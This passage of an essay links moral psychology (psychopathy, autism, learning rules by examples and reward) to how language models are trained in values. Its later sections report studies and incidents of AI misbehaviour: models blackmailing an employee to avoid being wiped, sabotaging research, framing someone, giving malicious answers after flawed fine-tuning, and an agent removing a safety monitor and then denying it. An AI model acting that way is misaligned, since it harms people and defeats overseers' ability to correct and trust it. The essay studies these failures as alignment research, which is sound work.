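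Experiments mostly support McGeer on this point. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children distinguished moral rules from conventions, even if they had trouble with a standard test of understanding other people's beliefs. In 1999 he measured how much autistic children sweated when they looked at pictures. Like other children, they sweated more at pictures of people in distress than at neutral ones. In *Feeling, Caring, Knowing* (2010), Alice Jones, Francesca Happé and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys and a comparison group. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could take another person's perspective but cared less about victims of aggression. The autistic boys found perspective-taking harder but cared about victims as much as the comparison group did.

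So Kennett is right that people can be deeply moral without easily reading what others feel, which means that one of the two abilities called empathy isn't needed for a conscience. But the autistic children in these studies responded to distress and cared about victims, so the studies can't show whether a person could have a conscience without these responses. The children also don't lack guilt or resentment. We therefore can't learn much from autism about whether Joel, who reads people well and feels no guilt, understands what he does wrong.

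Evidence from autism bears on the view that judging an act wrong is partly judging that resentment would be fitting. If that view is right, people who find others hard to read should be unsure when someone is to blame. Joseph Moran, Liane Young and colleagues reported something like this in *Impaired Theory of Mind for Moral Judgment in High-Functioning Autism* (2011). Non-autistic adults thought it worse to try to harm someone and fail than to harm someone by accident. Autistic adults did not reliably judge the two differently, although they agreed with the others about deliberate harm and had passed a standard test of understanding false beliefs.

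A rationalist can reasonably reply that judging an accident requires working out what the person knew, and that someone who finds this difficult will sometimes get it wrong even if he fully understands what an excuse is. The difference also appeared in only one kind of case, in a small sample, and it doesn't show that autistic people are worse at morality. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, has argued that the misunderstanding is mutual, since non-autistic people are often poor at reading autistic people. If he is right, non-autistic people should also be unreliable at judging when an autistic person is to blame.

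### What adult cases cannot show about learning

Even a psychopath who clearly understood moral wrongs would not show that people can learn about them without guilt or blame. He may never have felt much guilt himself, but he grew up among people who felt it and who blamed others. When he hit other children, they cried and got angry, and adults told him why he shouldn't have done it. Like the colour-blind woman who learned about red from her friends, he may depend on other people's reactions more than he realises. He may also have felt some guilt as a small child, when it could have made the most difference, and researchers who first meet him in prison cannot find out.

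If an adult psychopath failed to understand moral wrongs, it would be equally hard to say why, because psychopaths lack more than guilt. Finlay mentions that they also have deficits in fear and tend to act imprudently, and *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* describes severe difficulties in learning by conditioning. Someone who learns poorly from any kind of punishment may fail to learn moral rules for reasons unrelated to moral feeling.

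Upbringing also makes this evidence harder to interpret, because it may affect both guilt and moral understanding. Wilke and Goagoses list inherited differences, fearlessness, insecure attachment and parenting among the factors that researchers have linked to callous-unemotional traits. Some children may be less sensitive to other people's feelings from birth, while others may become detached to cope with a harsh home. A boy whose father shouts and hits him will probably also hear fewer explanations of how his acts affect others. If he reaches adulthood with little guilt and a poor grasp of what he owes people, his father's treatment may have caused both, and the lack of guilt need not have caused the poor understanding.

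To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow young children who show very little guilt but have warm parents who explain things patiently, and ask them about accidents, excuses and repair as well as which acts are wrong. If these children understood such things as well and as early as others, guilt would look much less important for learning. If they lagged behind but caught up, that would suggest guilt makes moral rules easier to learn but isn't the only way to learn them. Even then, their teachers would be people who feel guilt, and nobody has observed a community in which no one does.

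## What can be learned about moral rules without feeling

Suppose Joel had never felt guilt or resentment, but had a good memory, reasoned well and liked getting what he wanted. The people around him would still have these feelings, so he would see them object, complain and punish. He could infer what a rule covers from the acts they object to. He could also learn from what happens to him afterwards whether breaking it benefits him.

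### Inferring a rule from examples

People rarely state the exact limits of a rule. A teacher who wants a tidy floor says "That's against the rule" when a child drops a doll and walks off. This example fits a rule that only forbids children to leave toys on the floor, but it also fits one that forbids them to walk past toys someone else has left there as well. Joel has to work out which rule the teacher means.

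Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that people can settle such questions with a kind of statistical reasoning called the size principle, which also plays a part in how people learn words. May illustrates it with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). A friend on the phone has dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than five. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence if she were using the ten-sided one, because the six-sided die is about 460 times more likely than the ten-sided die to produce them.

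We can think of a rule as a die, with one side for each kind of act it forbids. If a rule covers *k* kinds of act, and each is equally likely to turn up as an example, then:

*probability of a particular series of n examples = (1/k)ⁿ*

Suppose the nursery has four kinds of toy. The narrow rule forbids leaving any of them on the floor, so it covers four kinds of act. The broad rule also forbids walking past any of them, so it covers eight. Joel sees the teacher object three times, always to a child who has left a toy. The probability of this series is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, under the broad one, so it is eight times as likely under the narrow rule. If Joel began by thinking the two rules equally likely, he should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9. If he began by thinking the broad rule four times as likely, he should now think the narrow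 one twice as likely. But if the teacher then scolds someone for walking past a ball, he has to give up the narrow rule.

Joel can do all this without caring about toys or the teacher. However, the calculation depends on the teacher's objections being a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If she notices only falling toys, because they make a noise, Joel has learned very little about whether the rule also forbids walking past toys.

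Judgment Misguided's *Learning social rules* (2016) describes research in which Nichols and colleagues showed people examples of rule-breaking where someone's action caused a certain result. People applied the rule to similar acts, but not to someone who merely failed to prevent the result. They applied it to such failures only when the examples included some.

The size principle can't be the whole explanation, because people can draw this conclusion from a single example, a finding that Ayars and Nichols (2017) discuss in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*. In Joel's nursery, one example would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to forbid only causing a result because most of the rules they already know are like that. In three studies, this expectation changed with the rules participants had learned before, which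 is evidence that it comes at least partly from experience.

Nichols, in *Rational rules* (2021), explains other moral distinctions in a similar way, including the one between harm that people intend and harm that they only foresee. In May's example, you might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will make her cry. A learner who has only heard people condemn the first kind of act should infer that the rule covers only that kind. May points out that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, are not intentional harms. Nichols can say that we learn about these from people's complaints, but he then has to explain the broad rules as well as the narrow ones.

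### The Hibbles and the Glerks

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested more directly how people judge whom a rule applies to. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, they showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, each labelled "This is against the rule." Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

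If nobody on the island may wear a ribbon, it would be a great coincidence for all four examples to come from a group that makes up a fifth of the population, but much less of one if the group made up four fifths. The researchers also gave two versions of the task to 120 children aged five to eight. The table compares how often people applied the rule to the other group with what the size principle predicts for a learner who starts with no preference.

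| Size of the group shown breaking the rule | Predicted | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% of the island | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% of the island | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults' answers changed in the predicted direction, but much less than they should have, and both adults and children applied the rule too widely. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out favouring rules that apply to everyone. But no single starting preference shared by all the adults would explain their answers, because it would have to be about 240 to 1 for the smallest group and only about 2 to 1 for the largest. Some participants probably paid little attention to group size.

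Seven- and eight-year-olds took group size into account in their judgments. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everybody, although they showed some sensitivity to the numbers when they put the rule into their own words. Most four-year-olds can already tell hitting from talking at story time, so they probably don't learn that difference mainly through statistics of this kind. But the experiment shows that older children and adults can learn the limits of a rule when breaking it has no victim and gives nobody a reason to feel guilty.

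### Learning from reward and penalty

Many evolutionary theorists think that humans inherit mental mechanisms specifically for social rules. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich propose that these mechanisms pick up the local rules and make people want to follow them for their own sake. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that we inherit something more general. We learn to follow norms partly through processes such as learning from reward, which other species share and which serve many other purposes. Children also develop the ability to think and argue about rules. They build it from reasoning and an understanding of other minds as they interact with the people around them.

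In *Is Morality a Gadget?* (2019), Heyes complains that researchers too readily assume an ability is innate because it appears early. In a well-known 2007 study, babies of six to ten months preferred a shape that seemed to help another shape up a hill to one that seemed to push it down. But the helper's scene ended with an attractive bounce and the hinderer's with a collision, so the babies may have just liked the bounce. Other research teams have found the preference in only 37% of their experiments.

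Heyes makes a similar argument about empathy. Newborns cry more at recordings of their own crying than at another newborn's, which suggests that they find crying upsetting because they have heard it while upset. If so, the distress that Hoffman's and Blair's accounts start from may be partly learned. This evidence shows that children could learn early moral responses through general processes, but not that they do. Heyes accepts that researchers would also need to observe what children experience in everyday life.

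A child who learns from a scolding presumably finds it unpleasant, but reward learning can work without anything unpleasant, as long as each outcome has a score. In a simple version, Joel keeps an estimate of how well an act turns out and adjusts it after each attempt:

*new estimate = old estimate + r × (outcome − old estimate)*

Here *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much he learns from each attempt. Suppose another child's sweets are worth 1 to Joel, leaving them alone is worth 0, and getting caught taking them subtracts 3. His estimate starts at 0 and *r* is 0.1. After one theft that nobody notices, his estimate rises to 0.1. If the teacher catches him next time, the outcome is 1 − 3 = −2, and his estimate falls to −0.11. Over many thefts, it will stay close to the average outcome, which is 1 − (3 × the chance of getting caught). The next table gives this average and what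 it would be if Joel felt guilt that lowered each outcome by 0.6, whether or not anyone saw him.

| Chance of getting caught | Value of stealing without guilt | Value of stealing with guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| 0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0 | +1.0 | +0.4 |

Without guilt, Joel learns to steal whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three. If he can tell when the teacher is looking, he will learn to behave well in front of her and steal when she leaves. A guilt penalty of 0.6 stops him when the chance is 0.2, because he would feel guilty even after she has gone, but it is too small to stop him when the chance falls below about 0.13. If nobody could possibly find out, he would leave the sweets alone only if the guilt penalty were greater than the value of the sweets.

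If he gets caught the first few times, he may also stop stealing and never discover that the teacher no longer watches. An observer who found him alone with the sweets, not touching them, might conclude that he had internalised the rule. But once he took one and got away with it, he would start to learn that he can steal without being punished.

The example treats guilt as one more penalty. With a 0.2 chance of getting caught, the Joel in this example would therefore want Nye's guilt-preventing pill, because he could then steal at an average profit of 0.4. Nye, however, thinks that feeling obliged not to steal gives nobody a reason to take the pill.

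Guilt may not be the only thing that motivates people to follow moral rules when nobody is watching. Nichols (2021), in *Is It Rational to Be Moral?*, argues that when people represent something as a rule, they often automatically feel motivated to follow it, even if it isn't a moral rule. For example, people tip at restaurants they will never return to. If Nichols is right, a person without guilt could still have an internal motive to follow moral rules. But he would have the same kind of motive to follow an arbitrary rule about ribbons, or a cruel rule.

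Nichols also doubts that children learn many moral rules through reward and punishment, since parents can tell them the rules. May replies that parents seldom explain the exceptions. A child who has heard "Don't lie" may learn that white lies are an exception because nobody punishes her for them and the ones people tell her don't hurt much. Joel can learn from the lack of punishment, but if lies never make him feel hurt or betrayed, he can't tell white lies from other lies by how much they hurt.

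Learners can also treat good results for other people as a reward. *Consequentialist Learning Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning* reports experiments in which 2,328 participants made 13 choices in realistic dilemmas, each between following a moral rule and doing what seemed to have the best consequences. After each choice, they saw the outcome. They came to rely more on whichever approach had worked better, and this carried over to later decisions about giving to charity. But these participants presumably cared about the people in the dilemmas. Someone who didn't would have had no reason to count an outcome as good because those people did well.

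### Railton on ethical learning

Railton (2020) thinks general-purpose learning could give an artificial system much more than a habit of avoiding penalties. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, he asks how such a system could become sensitive to ethical concerns, meaning that it would reliably notice the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately.

Railton compares moral learning to learning a language. Programs have learned to translate without built-in grammar, by forming internal models that predict large amounts of text. Babies also seem to learn by forming expectations and paying more attention when these fail. To predict what adults will do, a baby has to represent what they want and believe, even when it differs from what she wants and believes. She needs much of the same information to tell whether an act will hurt someone, whether it was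 deliberate, or whether a person can be trusted. Railton concludes that a system could learn about ethically relevant features much as it learns about everything else.

He accepts that guilt, loyalty and forgiveness greatly improve how people live together, but says that living by norms "does not seem to require such feelings". His example is organisations such as governments and companies, which make agreements and hold themselves to norms without a unified consciousness or emotions of their own. But these organisations are made up of people with emotions, and a company may keep its promises partly because its staff would be ashamed to break them. So the example doesn't show that norms would survive in a society where nobody felt anything.

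Railton also says that an artificial system could simulate other people's states without reliving them, if it models those people well and gives their goals weight in its decisions for their own sake. Learning to predict people could meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a robber who correctly predicts that a cashier will be terrified can use this to plan the robbery. Railton knows that manipulative people can do well by exploiting others' trust, but he argues that communities learn and achieve more when their members cooperate. This gives a system a reason to treat its partners well, but perhaps not when it would do better without them.

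Railton's evidence about human judgment comes partly from polls of his own students. About 80% say that you should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, but about 75% say that you shouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. To test whether people are recoiling from the use of physical force, Railton also asks about beckoning to a man so that he steps in front of the trolley, and 60% to 70% still say no. Yet 70% to 90% would wave five workers off the track, even though another worker would see the wave and step into the trolley's path.

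Railton thinks the students are asking what kind of person would do each thing. Most would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but not for pulling the switch or waving. This fits his view that people judge acts using a general model of human character, though he notes that the polls were not controlled experiments. The students also expected to feel guilty after pulling the switch and ashamed after pushing the man, and Railton thinks people imagine such feelings when they judge an act. A learner with no feelings could still try to predict what other people would feel, but would have no reactions of its own to consult.

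### Scope and moral standing

A participant in the ribbon experiment could learn who may wear ribbons without learning whether breaking the rule would wrong anyone. Similarly, the size principle helps a learner find the scope of a rule about hitting, meaning the acts and people it covers, but not its moral standing, meaning whether breaking it wrongs someone regardless of what an authority says. Reward and penalty don't reveal standing either, since a teacher can punish talking as heavily as hitting. According to Paladino, a philosopher who reviewed the book, Nichols holds in *Rational Rules* that to judge an act wrong is to classify it as the violation of a prohibition. If that were all, it would be wrong for a Glerk to wear a ribbon in the same sense that it is wrong to punch someone.

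Judgment Misguided makes a related objection, that people can learn a rule without understanding its purpose. A pupil who sees that a parallelogram can become a rectangle of the same area understands why the formula for its area works, and can use the idea elsewhere. Similarly, people who ask what voting rights are for will struggle to find a purpose that applies to men but not to women. A learner who relied only on examples would learn that only men may vote and have no reason to question it.

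The best reply is that a learner can also infer a rule's standing, from how people blame and excuse. Joel can notice whether "I didn't see her" lessens the blame, to whom people expect the offender to apologise, and who still protests when the teacher has allowed the act. Suppose the person affected protests despite the teacher's permission 80% of the time if a rule is moral, but only 10% of the time if it is a convention. Two such protests would then favour the rule being moral by 64 to 1. Joel can make this inference without feeling resentment himself, but it relies on other people's resentment.

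Several experiments suggest that people make inferences of this kind. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people use agreement as evidence of whether a claim is true for everyone. In *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols report that people are more likely to regard a moral claim as true for everyone when they hear that the vast majority accept it than when they hear that a bare majority do. May reports that Nichols compares this to an Australian child who thinks July is a winter month everywhere until she hears people in films call it summer. But agreement is only weak evidence of moral standing, because everyone may also agree about a convention.

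A learner can infer more from blame and punishment. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates a message to work as well as a harmful one, so they don't treat punishment only as something unpleasant to avoid. The message also depends on who is punishing. In three experiments with 1,254 participants, *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) found that observers judge the wrongness of the act and the motives of the authority together. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants rated how wrong the act was and how just, selfish or biased the authority was, before and after they saw the punishment. Their prior beliefs affected how much they changed their minds.

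It makes sense for Joel to consider the teacher's motives too. Suppose a fair teacher punishes nine in ten wrong acts and one in ten harmless ones. A single punishment from her is evidence that the act was wrong, because she is nine times as likely to punish a wrong act as a harmless one. If a bad-tempered teacher punishes nine in ten acts of both kinds, Joel can learn nothing about right and wrong from her punishments. Heyes adds that adults needn't intend to teach anything, because they "leak" their morality through their emotional behaviour and choice of words.

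This is a good answer to the view that only people who feel resentment can find out when others think it is fitting. But other people can be wrong about when it is fitting. Sytsma and colleagues simulated a population of 1,000 people. Those who thought a claim was either true for everyone or false for everyone changed their minds about it if at least 70% of the people they had observed disagreed with them. When the whole population started out thinking this way, it quickly came to agree unless opinion had been almost evenly divided at the start. It would have done so whether or not the claim was true. Similarly, if Joel grew up among slave owners, he could correctly infer that they regard helping a slave to escape as a serious moral wrong, and wrongly conclude that it is one.

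Most children with ordinary feelings would probably reach the same conclusion, so Joel's lack of guilt isn't the only obstacle. May's account of how Americans changed their minds about gay people suggests how feeling might help someone correct a moral mistake that nearly everyone shares. Many people learned that a daughter, friend or colleague they loved and respected was gay. They saw that it was inconsistent to respect that person's relationship and condemn others like it, and most responded by accepting them all. Joel could notice the inconsistency just as easily, but he could also remove it by condemning his daughter's relationship along with the rest. Unless he already gave some weight to her happiness, consistency alone would give him no reason to choose acceptance over condemnation.

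## How training passes values to language models, and where it fails

In its first stage of training, a language model learns from text full of people objecting, making excuses and apologising. It can therefore learn what moral rules cover from other people's resentment, much as Joel could. But the same text contains blackmailers, bullies and the murderous computers of science fiction, and a model that predicts text well can write their lines too. Developers use later training to influence which of these characters the model resembles when it answers a question or carries out a task.

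They have four main ways of doing this, and usually combine several.

| Method | What developers feed in | What changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing good conduct | Examples of a model behaving well | Similar responses become more likely | The model behaves well only in similar situations |
| Scoring outputs | Tasks, and a program that rates the model's responses | High-scoring responses become more likely | The model learns the program's mistakes |
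| Giving reasons | Examples that also explain why the conduct is right | The conduct and the explanation become more likely together | The model gives the explanation without acting on it |
| Describing a character | Articles and stories about how an AI behaves, and why | The model's expectations about what such an AI would do | The model learns the description as facts about someone else |

The methods differ in how much they reveal about why an act is right, which matters most in situations the developers did not foresee.

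### Good conduct, with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods after finding a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, a model handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It reads that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. In a typical case, the model wrote that this could be considered blackmail, but that it could not serve American interests once wiped. Like Joel at fifteen, it could name the wrong but did it anyway. Two similar tests gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

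Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the training. Most of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary conversations, without tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, the model apparently treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. A result from the sabotage test fits this explanation well: Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often when the AI in the story was called Claude, and even more when it had another name.

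Kutasov and colleagues first tried fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour. They generated thousands of dilemmas very similar to those in the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not misbehave. Training on these responses reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Using the scoring program from Anthropic's reward training to choose the examples worked even less well. The researchers think the program's scores were a poor measure of how a model should act in such situations.

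Next, they generated responses with an extra instruction, such as to be honest about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. In these responses, the model still resisted temptation, but it now also discussed why giving in would be wrong. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The table gives the size of each training set in tokens (words or pieces of words).

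| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice set, the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it. For example, someone who protects a power grid from hackers asks whether automatic defences should be able to shut down more of the network without human approval. Claude describes an earlier blackout caused by an automatic response, suggests safer ways to act quickly, and leaves the decision to the people responsible. These conversations don't resemble the test in which the model finds out about Kyle's affair. Yet training on them worked as well as training on a set 28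 times larger that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model did better on a wider audit of its behaviour.

A low rate of misbehaviour on a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the developers trained it on similar cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. Similarly, a child might learn to apologise for kicking over another child's tower but not for leaving her out of a party.

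It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice set, Claude drafted each answer, then reread it alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's guidelines and rewrote it to follow them more closely. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. The unrevised answers were also advice about ethical problems and presumably gave reasons too, so giving just any reasons was not enough. But the rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons. A cleaner experiment would keep the advice and its length the same and replace the good reasons with irrelevant ones.

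The model also wrote its reasons in its reply to the user, because the researchers had switched off its separate private reasoning for these examples. A model that learns to write a good explanation before acting well may act well because of the explanation. It may also have learned the two together, as one way of responding, just as a polite child learns to smile while saying thank you.

### Learning a character from documents

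Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave, and why, in a long document called Claude's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues tried to teach Claude the constitution's contents through documents like those used in the first stage of a model's training. Claude wrote these documents, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and some were critical of the constitution. The researchers trained a model on them, then fine-tuned it on a small set of general conversations so that it could answer questions.

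Models learned the same information better from documents than from conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and mainly learns from conversations how to use it. If new information appears only in a conversation, the model may instead learn that the AI in the conversation makes things up.

The documents changed behaviour as well as knowledge. A varied set of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, cut the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. A large set with more emphasis on stories about AIs behaving well cut it from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was written to be about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. They narrated the AI's thoughts as it set limits, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm. We can't compare the 19% directly with the 1% for the advice set, because that experiment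 began with a model that already had its usual safety training. Kutasov and colleagues think the stories' examples of good mental health mattered, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

Kutasov and colleagues also worried that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it, so that it could recite the text perfectly but ignore it when giving its own opinion or deciding what to do. To check, they trained many versions of a model on different sets of documents and tested each version with factual questions about the constitution, open-ended questions about values, and the blackmail test. Versions that remembered more of the constitution also tended to answer the open-ended questions better and resort to blackmail less often. They concluded that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

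This is good evidence that the documents did more than help the models memorize a text. It is weaker evidence that knowing the constitution improved behaviour, because some versions were trained on far more documents than others, and the extra documents could have improved memory and behaviour separately. Two other findings suggest that a model can remember the constitution without acting on it. Reward training improved the models' memory of the constitution without improving their answers to the open-ended questions. The models also answered differently when the researchers asked "what do you think" instead of "what does Claude think". This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, and even when the fine-tuning included good answers in line with the constitution.

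In the second finding, a model can predict what Claude would say but not reliably give that answer when speaking for itself. Similarly, the callous adolescents could say how another boy would feel after stealing but gave unusual answers about themselves. The comparison is limited because an adolescent knows who "you" refers to, and a model may not interpret the word correctly.

Later training did not erase the effect of the documents. When the researchers trained several versions of a smaller model by rewarding harmless behaviour, the versions already trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage.

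### The same examples, different values

In the nursery with the dropped doll, the teacher's objection fitted both a narrow rule and a broad one. Developers have the same problem when they train a model on examples of good conduct, which nearly always fit more than one value. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed how much this ambiguity matters with an experiment about cheese.

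In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining why it preferred certain cheeses. One copy's documents said it was because the cheeses were affordable, and the other's said it was because they were American. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which the model expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to choose cheaper things in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were identical, so the difference must have come from the reasons in the documents.

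Li and colleagues then used the method on tests like the one with Kyle. They wrote guidelines about self-preservation, which explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two larger models on documents about these guidelines, then on example conversations that followed them. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training only on examples that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents may add little when developers have plenty of examples, since in one of the two models, enough examples with written reasoning brought misbehaviour close to zero without them.

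*Model Spec Midtraining* also bears on an old dispute about whether moral education should give a learner clear rules or help the learner understand the point of them. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in a similar way. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls it a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution.

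To compare the two approaches, Li and colleagues wrote three sets of guidelines around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third, about as long as the second, split each rule into many more specific ones. Both longer versions led to less misbehaviour than the bare rules. Because extra detail helped too, this result counts against the view that only reasons help a model deal with new cases.

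Explaining the reasons for rules had a clearer advantage in stopping models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In one model, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20% after training on the bare rules, 12% after training on the more specific ones and 2% after training on the explanations. In the other model, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Similarly, a child who knows only that she mustn't hit may argue that kicking isn't hitting, but she can't easily argue this if she knows that the rule is there to stop people getting hurt.

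OpenAI has moved some way towards explaining values. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five of them: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company is also exploring training methods to teach these values and why they matter, but according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it hasn't yet shared the results.

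Mowshowitz thinks that, if anything, the contrast with Claude's constitution has grown, because OpenAI removed instructions to love humanity and to be curious, which it had treated as matters of style. He also quotes a new rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a test. This might help with the problem Kutasov and colleagues found, where a model seemed to mistake its situation for a story. But a model has to recognise its situation to see that the rule applies, and that recognition is what failed in their case.

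### What a permitted act teaches

Training on a few bad examples can affect much more than the behaviour in the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of these models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Qureshi's interview with Evans describes models that, after small changes to their training data, suggested stealing cargo from ships and inviting Hitler's cabinet to a historical dinner party.

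The same flawed code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had requested it for a class on security. In that case the model deceives nobody, so writing the code is no sign of bad character. A model seems to learn about both the code and the kind of AI that would write it, and the user's request changes what the code shows about that AI.

In separate 2025 papers, two groups, one including Daniel Tan and the other Nevan Wichers, turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. When developers can't easily remove bad behaviour from training examples, they add an instruction that requests or allows it. When they later remove the instruction, the model shows less of the behaviour than it would have after ordinary training.

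One explanation comes from how fine-tuning works. If the model gives the next token in an example a probability *p*, then:

*push towards that token = 1 − p*

Suppose the probability *p* of a malicious answer after an ordinary request is only 0.01. The push is then 0.99, and training changes the numbers inside the model a good deal. If an instruction to be malicious raises *p* to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. Because the instruction already makes the answer likely, training does less to make the model more malicious in general.

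The same reasoning works in reverse. Kutasov and colleagues placed an instruction to be ruthless before examples of very good behaviour. The instruction made misbehaviour more likely, and training on good behaviour in spite of it reduced later misbehaviour more than training without the instruction did. This looks like Freedman's forbidden-robot experiment, in which the milder threat had the more lasting effect. But the calculation above applies whether or not the model feels discomfort about acting out of character.

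Permission plays a different role here than in the visitor's questions to Nadia about hitting. Inoculation prompting can reduce the spread of bad behaviour even if the permitted act is still wrong, because its effect depends on whether the instruction makes the act less surprising. A model can learn less malice from a permitted lie without learning whether permission makes lying acceptable.

### How far the lessons carry

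*Teaching Claude Why* reports good results on particular tests, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of 0% on these tests does not guarantee safety. They also warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its reward training encouraged cheating. Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly. Lindsey adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

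Lindsey was explaining his team's plans, not reporting an experiment, so his assessment doesn't refute any particular result. But he was writing after incidents in which Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. He also notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers will therefore learn less from the reasons a model gives, even when those reasons are good.

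Other recent work is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

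The effects of reward training can also extend beyond the training tasks. OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations, and found improvements on several other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results with one openly available model but got much weaker results with others. Samyani and Jozdien think their training material may not have been good enough for the other models, which also had less room to improve.

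These findings are compatible with Lindsey's view. Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers could already describe and measure, so the agents could tell whether a method was working. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model has a good character, and the worst failures may come in situations that nobody thought to test. OpenAI has had this trouble too, and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

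### The comparison with induction

Teaching a model with reasons seems much like induction, the kind of discipline in which Nadia's father points out that her brother is crying because she took his truck. If Nadia gives the truck back, she might be learning not to take toys while her father is watching, or not to take toys that someone is using. She can tell from his explanation which lesson he means. The cheese experiment supports the comparison best, because the documents similarly determined what the models learned from identical examples.

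Other findings also suggest that giving reasons helps. Training on good conduct with ethical reasoning worked better than training on good conduct alone, and explanations did more than extra rules to keep models from twisting the rules. This evidence is stronger in one respect than the evidence on parents, because researchers can train copies of the same model differently and compare the results.

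The comparison fits less well because induction is usually about something the child has just done to someone in front of her. In the advice set, the model had harmed nobody and was discussing another person's problem, and the stories were about fictional AIs. This is more like reading to a child than disciplining her. The research on models also doesn't support Hoffman's warning about pressure, since reward training added to what models had gained from documents. But a low score presumably doesn't frighten a model, so we can't draw conclusions about children from that result.

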